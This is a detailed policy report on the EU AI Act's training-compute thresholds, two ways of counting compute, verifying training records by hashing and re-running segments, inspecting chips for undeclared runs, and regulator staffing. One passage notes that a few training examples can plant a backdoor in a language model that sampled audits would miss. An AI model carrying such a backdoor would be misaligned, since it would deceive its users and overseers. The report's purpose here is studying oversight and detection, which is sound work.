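The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. A model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a text description. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most advanced, which brings the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut this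 presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

The 10^25 threshold may not last. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one and that the Commission could change it on its own. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) cites an internal note that lists a review among the year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission does not seem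 to have revised the threshold or the guidelines since. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because the current figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

### Two ways to count

Developers may use any method that is accurate enough. The Commission describes two:

```
Hardware method:       C = N x L x H x U
Architecture method:   C ≈ 6 x P x D
```

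C is training compute in FLOP. The other symbols come from different records:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of chips | The cluster's job records |
| L | Time in use, in seconds | Start and stop times in the same records |
| H | Peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second | The manufacturer's data sheet |
| U | Average share of the peak speed that training achieved | Speed measurements in the experiment tracker, or counters on the chips |
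| P | Number of parameters (weights) | The configuration file or a checkpoint |
| D | Number of training tokens | The data-loading program, or steps multiplied by tokens per step |

The 6 in the architecture method is the approximate number of operations per weight needed to train the network on one token. Running the token through the network to make a prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more.

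Here is an invented run, with its compute counted both ways. It used 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 60 days at 40% utilisation. The model has 400 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens.

```
20,000 x 5,184,000 x 10^15 x 0.40       = 4.1 x 10^25
6 x 400 billion x 15 trillion           = 3.6 x 10^25
```

The results differ by about 15%, and both are well above the threshold.

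Several inputs are easy to get wrong. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer has to calculate compute for each period and add the results. Peak speed depends on the number format, since a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. In one European Commission example, a model with 2.6 billion parameters went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Using the size of the data set as D would make the compute figure 164 times too small.

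The architecture method also leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 x 10^25 from the simple formula and 4.06 x 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. Meta used long texts for only about 5% of the training, so the gap could be larger for models trained on more long texts.

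The Commission's test for when this omission is harmless seems to be a mistake. Its footnote says that a model's parameter count should be much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For an input of 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has more parameters than that. The 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites for the formula uses the network's width instead of its parameter count. A network 4,096 numbers wide would fail that test for the same input.

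### Using one method to check the other

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures. A large gap would suggest that the developer had left something out or made a mistake, and the regulator could then ask for the inputs. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Smaller gaps are normal. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

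To get one official figure, they would take the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). In an annex to the same study, they recommend the harmonic mean instead. The choice rarely matters, but it can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. If one method gave 0.72 x 10^25 and the other 1.44 x 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.02 x 10^25, just above the threshold, and the harmonic mean would be 0.96 x 10^25, just below it.

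The proposal has a more serious weakness, which is that the two figures may not be independent. Developers often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens they process per second and the number of operations per token. Putting that calculation into the hardware formula turns it into the architecture formula:

```
U              = (6 x P x tokens per second) / (N x H)
N x L x H x U  = 6 x P x tokens per second x L
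               = 6 x P x D
```

A developer who used the wrong P would get the same wrong answer from both calculations. If the two answers agree perfectly, a regulator should therefore ask how the developer measured U.

An inspector can get around this by calculating the utilisation that the reported compute implies. The chips in the invented run could have done at most 1.04 x 10^26 operations in 60 days. If the model needed 3.6 x 10^25, utilisation was 35%, which is plausible because language models typically train at 20% to 60%. If the developer had reported only half the tokens, the implied utilisation would be 17%, low enough to raise questions. But for a run that really reached 50%, leaving out half the tokens would give an unremarkable 25%. An inspector using this check would therefore find large mistakes but miss many factor-of-two errors.

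By the architecture method, pre-training the Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1.1 x 10^24 operations. Ai2 used about 40,700 GPU-days for the run. If the chips were Nvidia H100s, which each have a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, utilisation averaged about 30%, counting any time lost to faults.

Erben and colleagues suggest estimating chip-hours from a run's energy use. This could provide a more independent check because it doesn't depend on the developer's count of weights or tokens. None of these comparisons would expose a developer that falsified all the inputs consistently.

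For the hardware method, Erben and colleagues would accept the average number of chips, their average utilisation and the total running time. A separate log for each chip would be unwieldy, because some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. They prefer this method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a developer's methods.

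### Models that use only some of their weights

The most consequential mistake is probably to use the wrong number of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The weights it uses for a token are its active parameters. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active, and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

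```
Total parameters:    6 x 1 trillion x 15 trillion    = 9.0 x 10^25
Active parameters:   6 x 32 billion x 15 trillion    = 2.9 x 10^24
```

The first result is nine times the threshold, while the second is less than a third of it. The active count is the right one, because the chips do almost no arithmetic for experts that a token doesn't use. Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend it. The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but offers the formula only for "some dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. For other designs, it tells developers to multiply the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass, which leads to the active count. A developer who used the formula with the total count here would overstate the compute by a factor of 31.

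Hardware records would reveal this mistake. If the run used 2,000 of the same chips for 50 days, they could have done at most 8.6 x 10^24 operations. The active count implies a utilisation of 33%, while the total count implies more than 1,000%, which is impossible.

### What goes into the total

Even a perfect measurement of every chip would not settle which work belongs to a model. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the 10^25 threshold, this works out as follows:

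| Computation | Included? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly adjusts the weights | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other helper models | No |
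| Testing the finished model | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the computation that directly adjusts the weights, so the same model can have two correct compute figures, depending on the legal question.

The rule on discarded samples can decide whether a model falls above or below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. To supply some of those tokens, a teacher model with 400 billion weights generated 10 trillion, of which the developer kept the best 1 trillion and discarded the rest. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, because the teacher's weights aren't being updated.

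| What the developer counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Training the new model | 6.3 x 10^24 |
| The same, plus writing the text it kept | 7.1 x 10^24 |
| The same, plus writing the text it threw away | 1.4 x 10^25 |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 5.0 x 10^25 |

The third total is the correct one under the Commission's rules if the synthetic text is private. The developer has to count the compute used to generate the discarded text because it could not have selected the best tenth without generating the rest. But it can leave out the compute used to train the teacher, even though that was more than twice as much as everything else combined.

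Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data and report only the first total. They point out that the same sample could take ten times as much compute to produce under a stricter filter. They also don't want the rules to favour developers who buy synthetic data over those who make it. These are reasonable objections, but under their rule a developer could use most of its compute to generate reusable synthetic data and report none of that compute.

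The Commission's version makes record-keeping difficult because a developer has little reason to count text it discarded, and if it bought the data, only the supplier may know how much there was. The version also exempts public data, so if the developer in the example published its synthetic text, its total could fall to 6.3 x 10^24, below the threshold, without any change to the model. Few developers would want to give competitors such a valuable data set, but one close to the threshold might consider it.

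Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. In the extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 x 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. The formula 6 x P x D covers only the learning, so it would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to choose moves, and the Commission's general rule seems to require counting the compute a language model uses to generate its attempts.

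Failed experiments are simpler in principle, since the Commission excludes them. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face would count the main run but not the trials and debugging. But the cluster's records list both as jobs on the same chips, and adding up all the jobs would overstate the total by 58%. Somebody has to label each job, preferably when it runs. This can be difficult because a job's status may change later. Marin's abandoned final phase was part of the main run until the team decided not to use it, and only then became an experiment that the staff learned from.

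To limit the work, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of smaller techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. This seems sensible for preference tuning, which often takes a tiny fraction of the compute. But 20% is a lot for the largest models. In the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter run, it is 7.2 x 10^24 operations, more than the entire training of the 70-billion-parameter model above.

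### How accurate the number has to be

The European Commission asks for an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, along with a record of the method, assumptions and uncertainties. A developer that reports 9 x 10^24 would meet this standard if the true figure were anywhere between 6.3 x 10^24 and 1.17 x 10^25. That range includes the threshold, so a reported figure just below the threshold doesn't prove that the true figure is below it.

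The margin is narrower than the average gap between the two methods, which suggests that some developers will have to check their inputs more carefully. Utilisation is often the least reliable input. In another of its examples, the Commission takes 370,000 GPU-hours from a model's public documentation, assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 x 10^23 FLOP. The result would be 2.6 x 10^23 at 20% utilisation and 7.9 x 10^23 at 60%. A developer that has measured its own training speed should be able to calculate utilisation rather than guess it.

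The margin also allows for error in the first estimate, which often comes before the logs exist. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. Erben and colleagues suggest an initial notice when the developer commits the chips, typically three to four weeks before training, then a fuller report after training and another once the model is final. The first notice would give the planned number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest likely durations. The later reports could replace these with measurements, showing the regulator how accurate the developer's estimates were.

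### What other standard numbers would need

Training compute is about as simple as a standard number can be, since both methods only multiply a few quantities together. It still needs precise definitions, rules on what to include, a tolerance and a second source to check it against. A less familiar figure, such as the share of compute used for reinforcement learning, would need these too. For example, regulators would have to decide whether to include the compute used to generate the model's attempts, and how to count a stage that mixes reinforcement learning with imitation.

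The compute total also leaves out most of what the logs contain. Training a 200-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens takes the same compute as training the 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion. Marin's total would have been the same if no benchmark questions had got into its data, and Anthropic's would have been the same if its reward software had never been given the models' reasoning.

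Regulators could keep some of this information by asking for the inputs as well as the total. Six numbers for each training stage would fit on one page, and Erben and colleagues already want developers to have most of them ready. If the Commission later changed its rule on synthetic data, it could recalculate old totals, as long as developers had listed the compute used to generate that data separately.

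## Checking that the records are true

A developer that falsified all its records consistently would pass every check described so far. To catch this, an auditor needs evidence that the developer doesn't fully control. The main ways to get it are to repeat part of the training and to inspect the chips used.

### Fixing a record in time

Stopping a developer from rewriting its records later is the easiest part of the problem. The developer computes a hash of each file and sends the regulator only the hash. A common kind of hash is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the file, so hashes of all 500 checkpoints from the invented trillion-weight run would take up 16 kilobytes, while the checkpoints take up 7 petabytes. A rival could guess the contents of a short file, such as a configuration file, by hashing likely versions until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random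 number to the file before hashing it.

Including each hash in the next one also fixes the order of the records:

```
Entry 1 = hash(configuration file)
Entry 2 = hash(checkpoint at step 1,000 + entry 1)
Entry 3 = hash(checkpoint at step 2,000 + entry 2)
```

This is an append-only log. The developer can add entries, but changing an old file would change its entry and every later one. A regulator who holds only entry 3 can therefore detect a change to any of the three files. A digital signature on each entry proves who sent it, and the regulator can note when it arrived.

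Hashes can also expose honest mistakes. Comparing hashes would have shown Marin within minutes that its cluster still held the uncorrected copy of its data.

But a log like this doesn't make the records true. If a developer trained with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 but wrote 0.0003 in the configuration file before hashing it, the log would preserve the false figure. Somebody still has to check the contents by repeating some of the computation, as Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *ReplayAudit* (2026).

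### Re-running part of the training

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. It relies on a training transcript, which consists of the hyperparameters, the ordered training data and the checkpoints. For the invented run, an audit would go like this:

1. Before training, the developer sends the regulator hashes of its code, settings and ordered data.
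2. During training, it saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and sends the hash.
3. After training, the auditor draws a segment at random, such as steps 212,000 to 213,000.
4. The developer supplies the checkpoints at both ends and the data in between, and the auditor checks them against the hashes.
5. The auditor trains for 1,000 steps from the first checkpoint and compares the result with the second.

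The random draw has to come after the hashes, or the developer could prepare accurate records for only the segments it knew the auditor would check. Each checkpoint also has to include the optimiser's state, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator.

The comparison normally allows a small error. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calculates this error by dividing the distance between the two results by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the results are 0.1 apart, the error is 1%.

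Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle who had trained a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) argues that a regulator has a harder task, because the developer knows the true transcript and may spend more than the original training cost to produce a false one. Later research showed that some early schemes accepted forged records.

The cost of an audit depends mostly on how much falsification the auditor wants to catch. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give the chance of catching at least one false segment:

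```
chance = 1 - (1 - share of segments that are false)^(segments re-run)
```

Each of the invented run's 500 segments takes 0.2% of its compute. For a 90% chance of detection, the auditor would need to re-run this many:

| Share of segments that are false | Segments to re-run | Share of the original compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 22 | 4.4% |
| 1% | 230 | 46% |

The last figure drops to 184 segments if the auditor never draws the same segment twice, which is still more than a third of the run. If the original run cost $500 million, re-running 22 segments would cost about $22 million.

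An auditor who checks a sample of segments can catch a false one only if the sample includes it. Later segments can pass, because the developer may have trained correctly from the altered weights. Small changes are therefore hard to find. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few examples in the training data may be enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Checking only a sample of segments could not rule out a backdoor.

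The developer's own metric series can help the auditor choose which training steps to check, though not reliably. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights and ranked the steps by how unusual their losses and weight changes were. The most unusual steps included 9 of the 15 where the researchers had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped an update. Compared with choosing steps purely at random, favouring unusual steps in a test on a smaller model cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of learning-rate change, but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. The savings are optimistic because the researchers knew which faults they were looking for when they set the number of checks.

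### Why identical code gives different numbers

Two honest runs of the same program can end with different weights. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect the result. For a machine that keeps three digits:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4   ->   100 + 0.4   ->   100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)   ->   100 + 0.8   ->   101
```

A GPU splits a long sum into many parts and works on them at once, and different types of GPU split it differently. The resulting rounding differences are tiny at first but grow over many steps. Allowing for them when comparing results avoids false accusations, but also lets through any falsification small enough to look like rounding.

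The simplest solution is for the auditor to use the same type of chip. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that repeating a run on one type of GPU gave identical results each time, but running it on other types gave different results. Large clusters complicate this further, because changing the number of machines can change the order of the sums and the order of the data.

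Srivastava and colleagues also developed a method that works across GPU types. The developer calculates with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds after each layer of the network, which usually removes the differences between GPUs' results. Rounding fails only when results fall close to a boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, the first result rounds to 2 and the second to 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those decisions.

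The method is "optimistic" because everyone assumes the training was honest unless an auditor objects. An auditor who objects repeats the whole run and compares hashes with the developer. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 500 checkpoints, about nine comparisons would identify the disputed segment, and a judge would have to repeat only that one.

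The researchers got exact matches on three types of GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 18 to 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the model at every step.

The log's size would still be a problem for a large run. Each step in the GPT-2 test covered only 512 tokens, so the log grew by at least 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run of one trillion tokens would produce 35 petabytes of rounding decisions, five times as much as the invented run's checkpoints, and a bigger model would produce more. Auditors needed fewer than one in ten million of the logged decisions, but nobody has yet found a good way to predict which ones they will need.

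Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the differences by forcing every chip to do each sum in the same order. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for about a month. They published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a gaming GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same result.

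This exactness made training about five times as expensive as with standard software. At the speed the team measured on one machine, an auditor with a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to check each step and nearly two and a half years to check the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps.

No large developer would accept a fivefold increase in cost, but exact replay may be much cheaper if the auditor doesn't need it to work on every kind of chip. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. This is encouraging, but a pre-training run on thousands of chips is far larger.

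### Testing the data without repeating the training

Choi and colleagues found a test that takes less compute, so an auditor can apply it to every segment. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Suppose a developer claims to have used certain documents between checkpoints 7 and 8. The auditor measures the model's loss on 1% of them at several checkpoints and compares it with the loss on text that the developer kept out of training. If the claim is true, the advantage should jump at checkpoint 8.

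These tests add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run, because the model only has to read the samples. Choi and colleagues tried them on a version of GPT-2 and on models with up to 1 billion weights. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

The tests exposed transcripts that joined two different runs, contained invented checkpoints or listed data the model had not been trained on. They could not detect undeclared data, because an auditor can't test for documents that the transcript doesn't list. Re-running a segment detected undeclared data even when the researchers had added only 5% more data from a different source. Both checks would probably miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so the method can't yet settle a copyright dispute.

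The researchers also propose computing the random seed from a hash of the training data. Changing one letter in one document would then completely change the starting weights and the order of the data. This would make it very hard for a developer to construct a second data set that appeared to lead to the same model.

Measurements without checkpoints are much weaker evidence. Nguyen and colleagues tested 2,700 runs of very small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights each, to see whether statistics from each step looked like those of an honest run. The checks caught strong tampering with the gradients, but no statistical test they tried could separate honest runs from fabricated ones that copied real statistics. They caught cheats mainly by re-running random segments. A regulator who collected only loss curves would therefore have little protection against a careful forger.

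The full check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the network once, mostly because the auditor trained a reference model. Re-running the segments of each submission took less than 1.5 seconds.

Reinforcement learning is the biggest gap in all these methods. The model produces its own training data during the run, so the developer can't send a hash of it beforehand. An auditor could still check parts of the process by rescoring saved attempts with the reward software and repeating the weight updates. Rescoring would also show what the reward software received, which is where Anthropic's error occurred. It is harder to prove that the saved attempts came from the model, especially if they involved live websites or other systems that have since changed.

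### Finding runs that nobody declared

A perfect re-run proves only that the declared training took place. The developer could have trained another model and kept no records of it. Shavit's 2023 design tries to close this gap with measures at three points:

- **Chips.** Built-in software (firmware) occasionally copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it. It does this at random moments, so that the developer can't swap in a harmless model beforehand.
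- **Data centres.** The developer keeps a training transcript for every run and has to match each hash to one of them. An auditor then checks the transcript by re-running segments.
- **The supply chain.** Governments track specialised AI chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know who owns each one.

Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. They need to find only one chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run. Shavit calculates the number of chips to inspect in each period as follows:

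```
s = ln(1 - p) / ln(1 - H/(a x T x C) x (1 - e^(-f x Tm))) x Tm/T
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Desired chance of detection | 90% |
| H | Size of the run to catch | about 10^25 operations |
| a | Operations per chip per day | 2.6 x 10^20 (three times an H100) |
| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
| Tm | Length of an inspection period | 30 days |
| C | Number of chips in the world | 10 million |
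| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

A run of this size would need about 1,270 chips, or 0.0127% of the total. Each chip has a 95% chance of storing at least one snapshot in 30 days, so a single random inspection has about a 0.0121% chance of finding one. A 90% chance of finding at least one takes about 19,000 inspections every 30 days, or 232,000 a year. That would require 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

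Strictly, the guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as H. A snapshot from the first half of such a run would look the same as one from a permitted run that stopped at that point.

### Do Shavit's assumptions still hold?

Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but it may be too low now. At $2 per chip-hour, the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed for 2026 would alone rent about 2.9 million chips for the whole year. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips and shrinks as the run to be caught gets larger:

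| Chips in the world | Inspections a year to catch 10^25 operations | To catch 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 229,000 | 23,000 |
| 30 million | 688,000 | 69,000 |
| 100 million | 2.3 million | 229,000 |

The first figure is slightly below Shavit's because his example run is slightly smaller than 10^25. If governments raised the threshold to 10^26, even 100 million chips would need only about 230 inspectors, at 1,000 inspections per person.

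The formula is also cautious in assuming that a forbidden run would use its chips at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run would need two and a half times as many chips, so inspectors would need to check 60% fewer.

A national regulator watching one company has a much easier job. By Shavit's figures, about 770 inspections a year, which one inspector could do, would be enough to catch a run of this size among 100,000 H100s.

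Changes in training methods threaten the design more than growth in the number of chips does. Ai2's preference tuning of Tülu 3 took about 5 x 10^20 operations, which is 1/20,000 of a run of 10^25 operations. Catching a run that small by random inspection would take more inspections each year than there are chips. The design also relies on transcripts being hard to forge, and reinforcement learning makes that harder to ensure.

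Spreading a run across several data centres is less of a problem for Shavit's proposal, because inspectors would sample chips wherever they are. But spreading a run out would defeat a system that exempted small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of around 5,000 chips in different places could carry out a large run together.

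The practical obstacles are even larger. Many existing chips lack the security features the firmware needs, and governments may not be able to find them all. The chips also run other programs, such as climate models, and the firmware has no simple way to tell these from training. Developers would even have to keep transcripts of small trial runs, because an inspector couldn't otherwise tell whether a snapshot came from a trial or a forbidden run. AI agents can launch hundreds of experiments in a couple of days, and each would need a transcript.

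### Protecting the developer's secrets

A transcript contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal, so Shavit suggests re-running segments in a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have inspected and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer loads its data and checkpoints, the cluster checks them against the hashes and re-runs the segment, and the auditor learns only whether the segment passed the check.

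Such a cluster would need to match the developer's hardware closely, so Shavit expects that each type of chip might need its own cluster. A small cluster would also be slow. If the invented run took 69 days, a cluster one-twentieth the size of the developer's would need almost three days per segment and about two months for 22 segments.

Choi and colleagues suggest a way for the auditor to use less hardware. The developer re-runs the chosen segment on its own machines and saves checkpoints at shorter intervals. The auditor picks one of the shorter segments, and they repeat the process until the segment is short enough for the auditor to check with the hardware it has.

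Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for a shared cluster. They let anyone check mathematically that a computation was correct without seeing the data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes several systems that apply them to training. Training is much harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because it involves gradients, the optimiser's state and random sampling. Srivastava and colleagues cite one system that took 22 minutes per training step for an image model with about 10 million weights, while their own method took 6 seconds. At 22 minutes a step, 500,000 steps would take about 21 years, even for a model 100,000 times smaller than this report's invented model.

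A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality may not need such strong protection. Its inspectors could supervise a re-run on the developer's premises, though they would have to trust the developer's machines.

### What works now and what needs new hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 20 ways to verify how organisations use thousands of AI chips. It groups the most promising into six layers that could each provide evidence separately.

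| Layer | How it works | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run and sign the record | Secure designs, and possibly replacement chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between chips for analysis | Devices that both sides trust, and software to analyse the data |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did | Sensors, trusted clusters and better tests for false records |
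| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Little new technology |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Little new technology |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments collect evidence by their own means | Little new technology, but other countries can't easily check the results |

In attestation, each chip uses a secret key it holds to sign a statement about the software it is running. Some chips can already do this, but anyone who extracted a key could sign false statements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents attestation as a way to report compute, data and training techniques without exposing trade secrets. It lists physical tampering, leaks of private data and the long lead time for new hardware among the unsolved problems.

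Baker and colleagues conclude that until research makes substantial progress, determined governments could probably get around all the layers based on chips and devices. Scher and Thiergart think one kind of tamper-proof device could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years, but most of their other proposals would need years of research.

Inspectors could physically count a developer's chips without any new technology and compare the chips' total working time with the jobs the developer declares. But the developer would have to account for nearly all of that time. A company with 100,000 H100s has 9 million chip-days available in 90 days, and a training run of 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation needs about 290,000 chip-days. Leaving just over 3% of the time unexplained would therefore be enough to hide such a run.

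Both reviews assume that the cheat is a government with large resources. A company that lies to its own regulator is in a weaker position because it risks large fines, and because falsifying the records of a big run would probably require help from several engineers, any of whom might report it. Interviews, whistleblower protection and a few supervised re-runs therefore seem a better start for a national regulator than new chips.

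The regulator would need to start collecting hashes before the training it might want to check, because a hash sent afterwards can't prove what existed during the run. Sending hashes would cost developers almost nothing, but keeping every checkpoint would be expensive. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage by drawing segments soon after the developer has committed to them, so that the developer can delete the other checkpoints. For the invented run, keeping the checkpoints at both ends of 22 segments would take about 0.6 petabytes instead of 7. The regulator would have to keep the total number of draws secret, since a developer that knew it had seen the last one could falsify the rest of the run without risking a re-run.

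## The expert staff needed, and what sampling and software can save

Interpreting even an accurate record takes people who know what a normal training run looks like, and most of them work for the developers.

### The skills

Reading a developer's records takes several kinds of expertise, which one person rarely combines.

| Skill | What a reviewer uses it for |
|---|---|
| Large-scale training engineering | Telling an ordinary restart from a rescue attempt that changed the model |
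| Reinforcement learning | Finding out what the reward software could see and what it rewarded |
| Data engineering | Tracing which text the run loaded, including outdated copies |
| Security | Judging whether somebody could have altered the logs or copied a checkpoint |
| Statistics | Working out how much a sample proves |
| Audit | Comparing what the developer did with what it declared |
| Law | Wording requests, and deciding whether a finding breaks a rule |

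These people need to work together. In Marin's abandoned final phase, for example, a training engineer would have noticed the shift in the loss, but explaining it required knowing how the team had shuffled the data. If Marin had published test scores from that phase, a lawyer might have had to decide whether the benchmark questions in the training data made those scores misleading.

Interpreting test results takes the same mix of expertise. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, point out that 99% accuracy in detecting objects may be good enough for a security camera but unacceptable for a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians. They also report that the national authorities responsible for much of the AI Act have, depending on the country, limited or no technical expertise in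 assessing AI.

The AI Office is trying to hire people with most of these skills. The European Commission's call for applicants, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), describes ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in large-scale pre-training and post-training, the security of model weights, and auditing. The Office is also seeking lawyers, paralegals to manage case files, and operations staff to notice inconsistencies and missed deadlines. The call has no separate profile for data engineers, which seems an oversight, because records are particularly useful for showing what data a run used.

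### The staff regulators have

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Commissioner Virkkunen. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity experience helps with protecting records and detecting tampering, but it doesn't teach staff to recognize a healthy loss curve.

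The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can alert the Office to serious risks, and the Office can appoint its members to evaluate models. But the members are advisers, so the Office can't count on them for months of routine reading.

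The EU AI Office has grown slowly. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn over $1 million, as much as 8 to 18 of the Office's specialists combined. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about 20 months later.

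The 2026 recruitment call may not help much. It covers about 40 posts across all its profiles during 2027, if the budget allows. Contracts initially last one year and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a Commission test. A specialist who needs a year to learn how the main developers keep their records could be useful for five years at most.

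Outsiders have called for a much larger staff. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the units for AI compliance and safety should have at least 200 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Both figures are for supervision, so they aren't comparable with the Office's total of 140, which includes people who promote AI in Europe.

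Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew faster. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Transformer suggests several reasons: AISI began with £100 million to the AI Office's €46.5 million, it can pay more than usual civil service rates, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. At least two AI Office employees moved to AISI in 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does similar work in the United States, was reportedly getting a new director, Chris Fall, in April 2026 (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*). Neither country has a law like Article 91 that would let its institute demand training records.

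Some of this shortage is probably permanent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments are struggling to provide. Regulators therefore need to know how much work the records would create.

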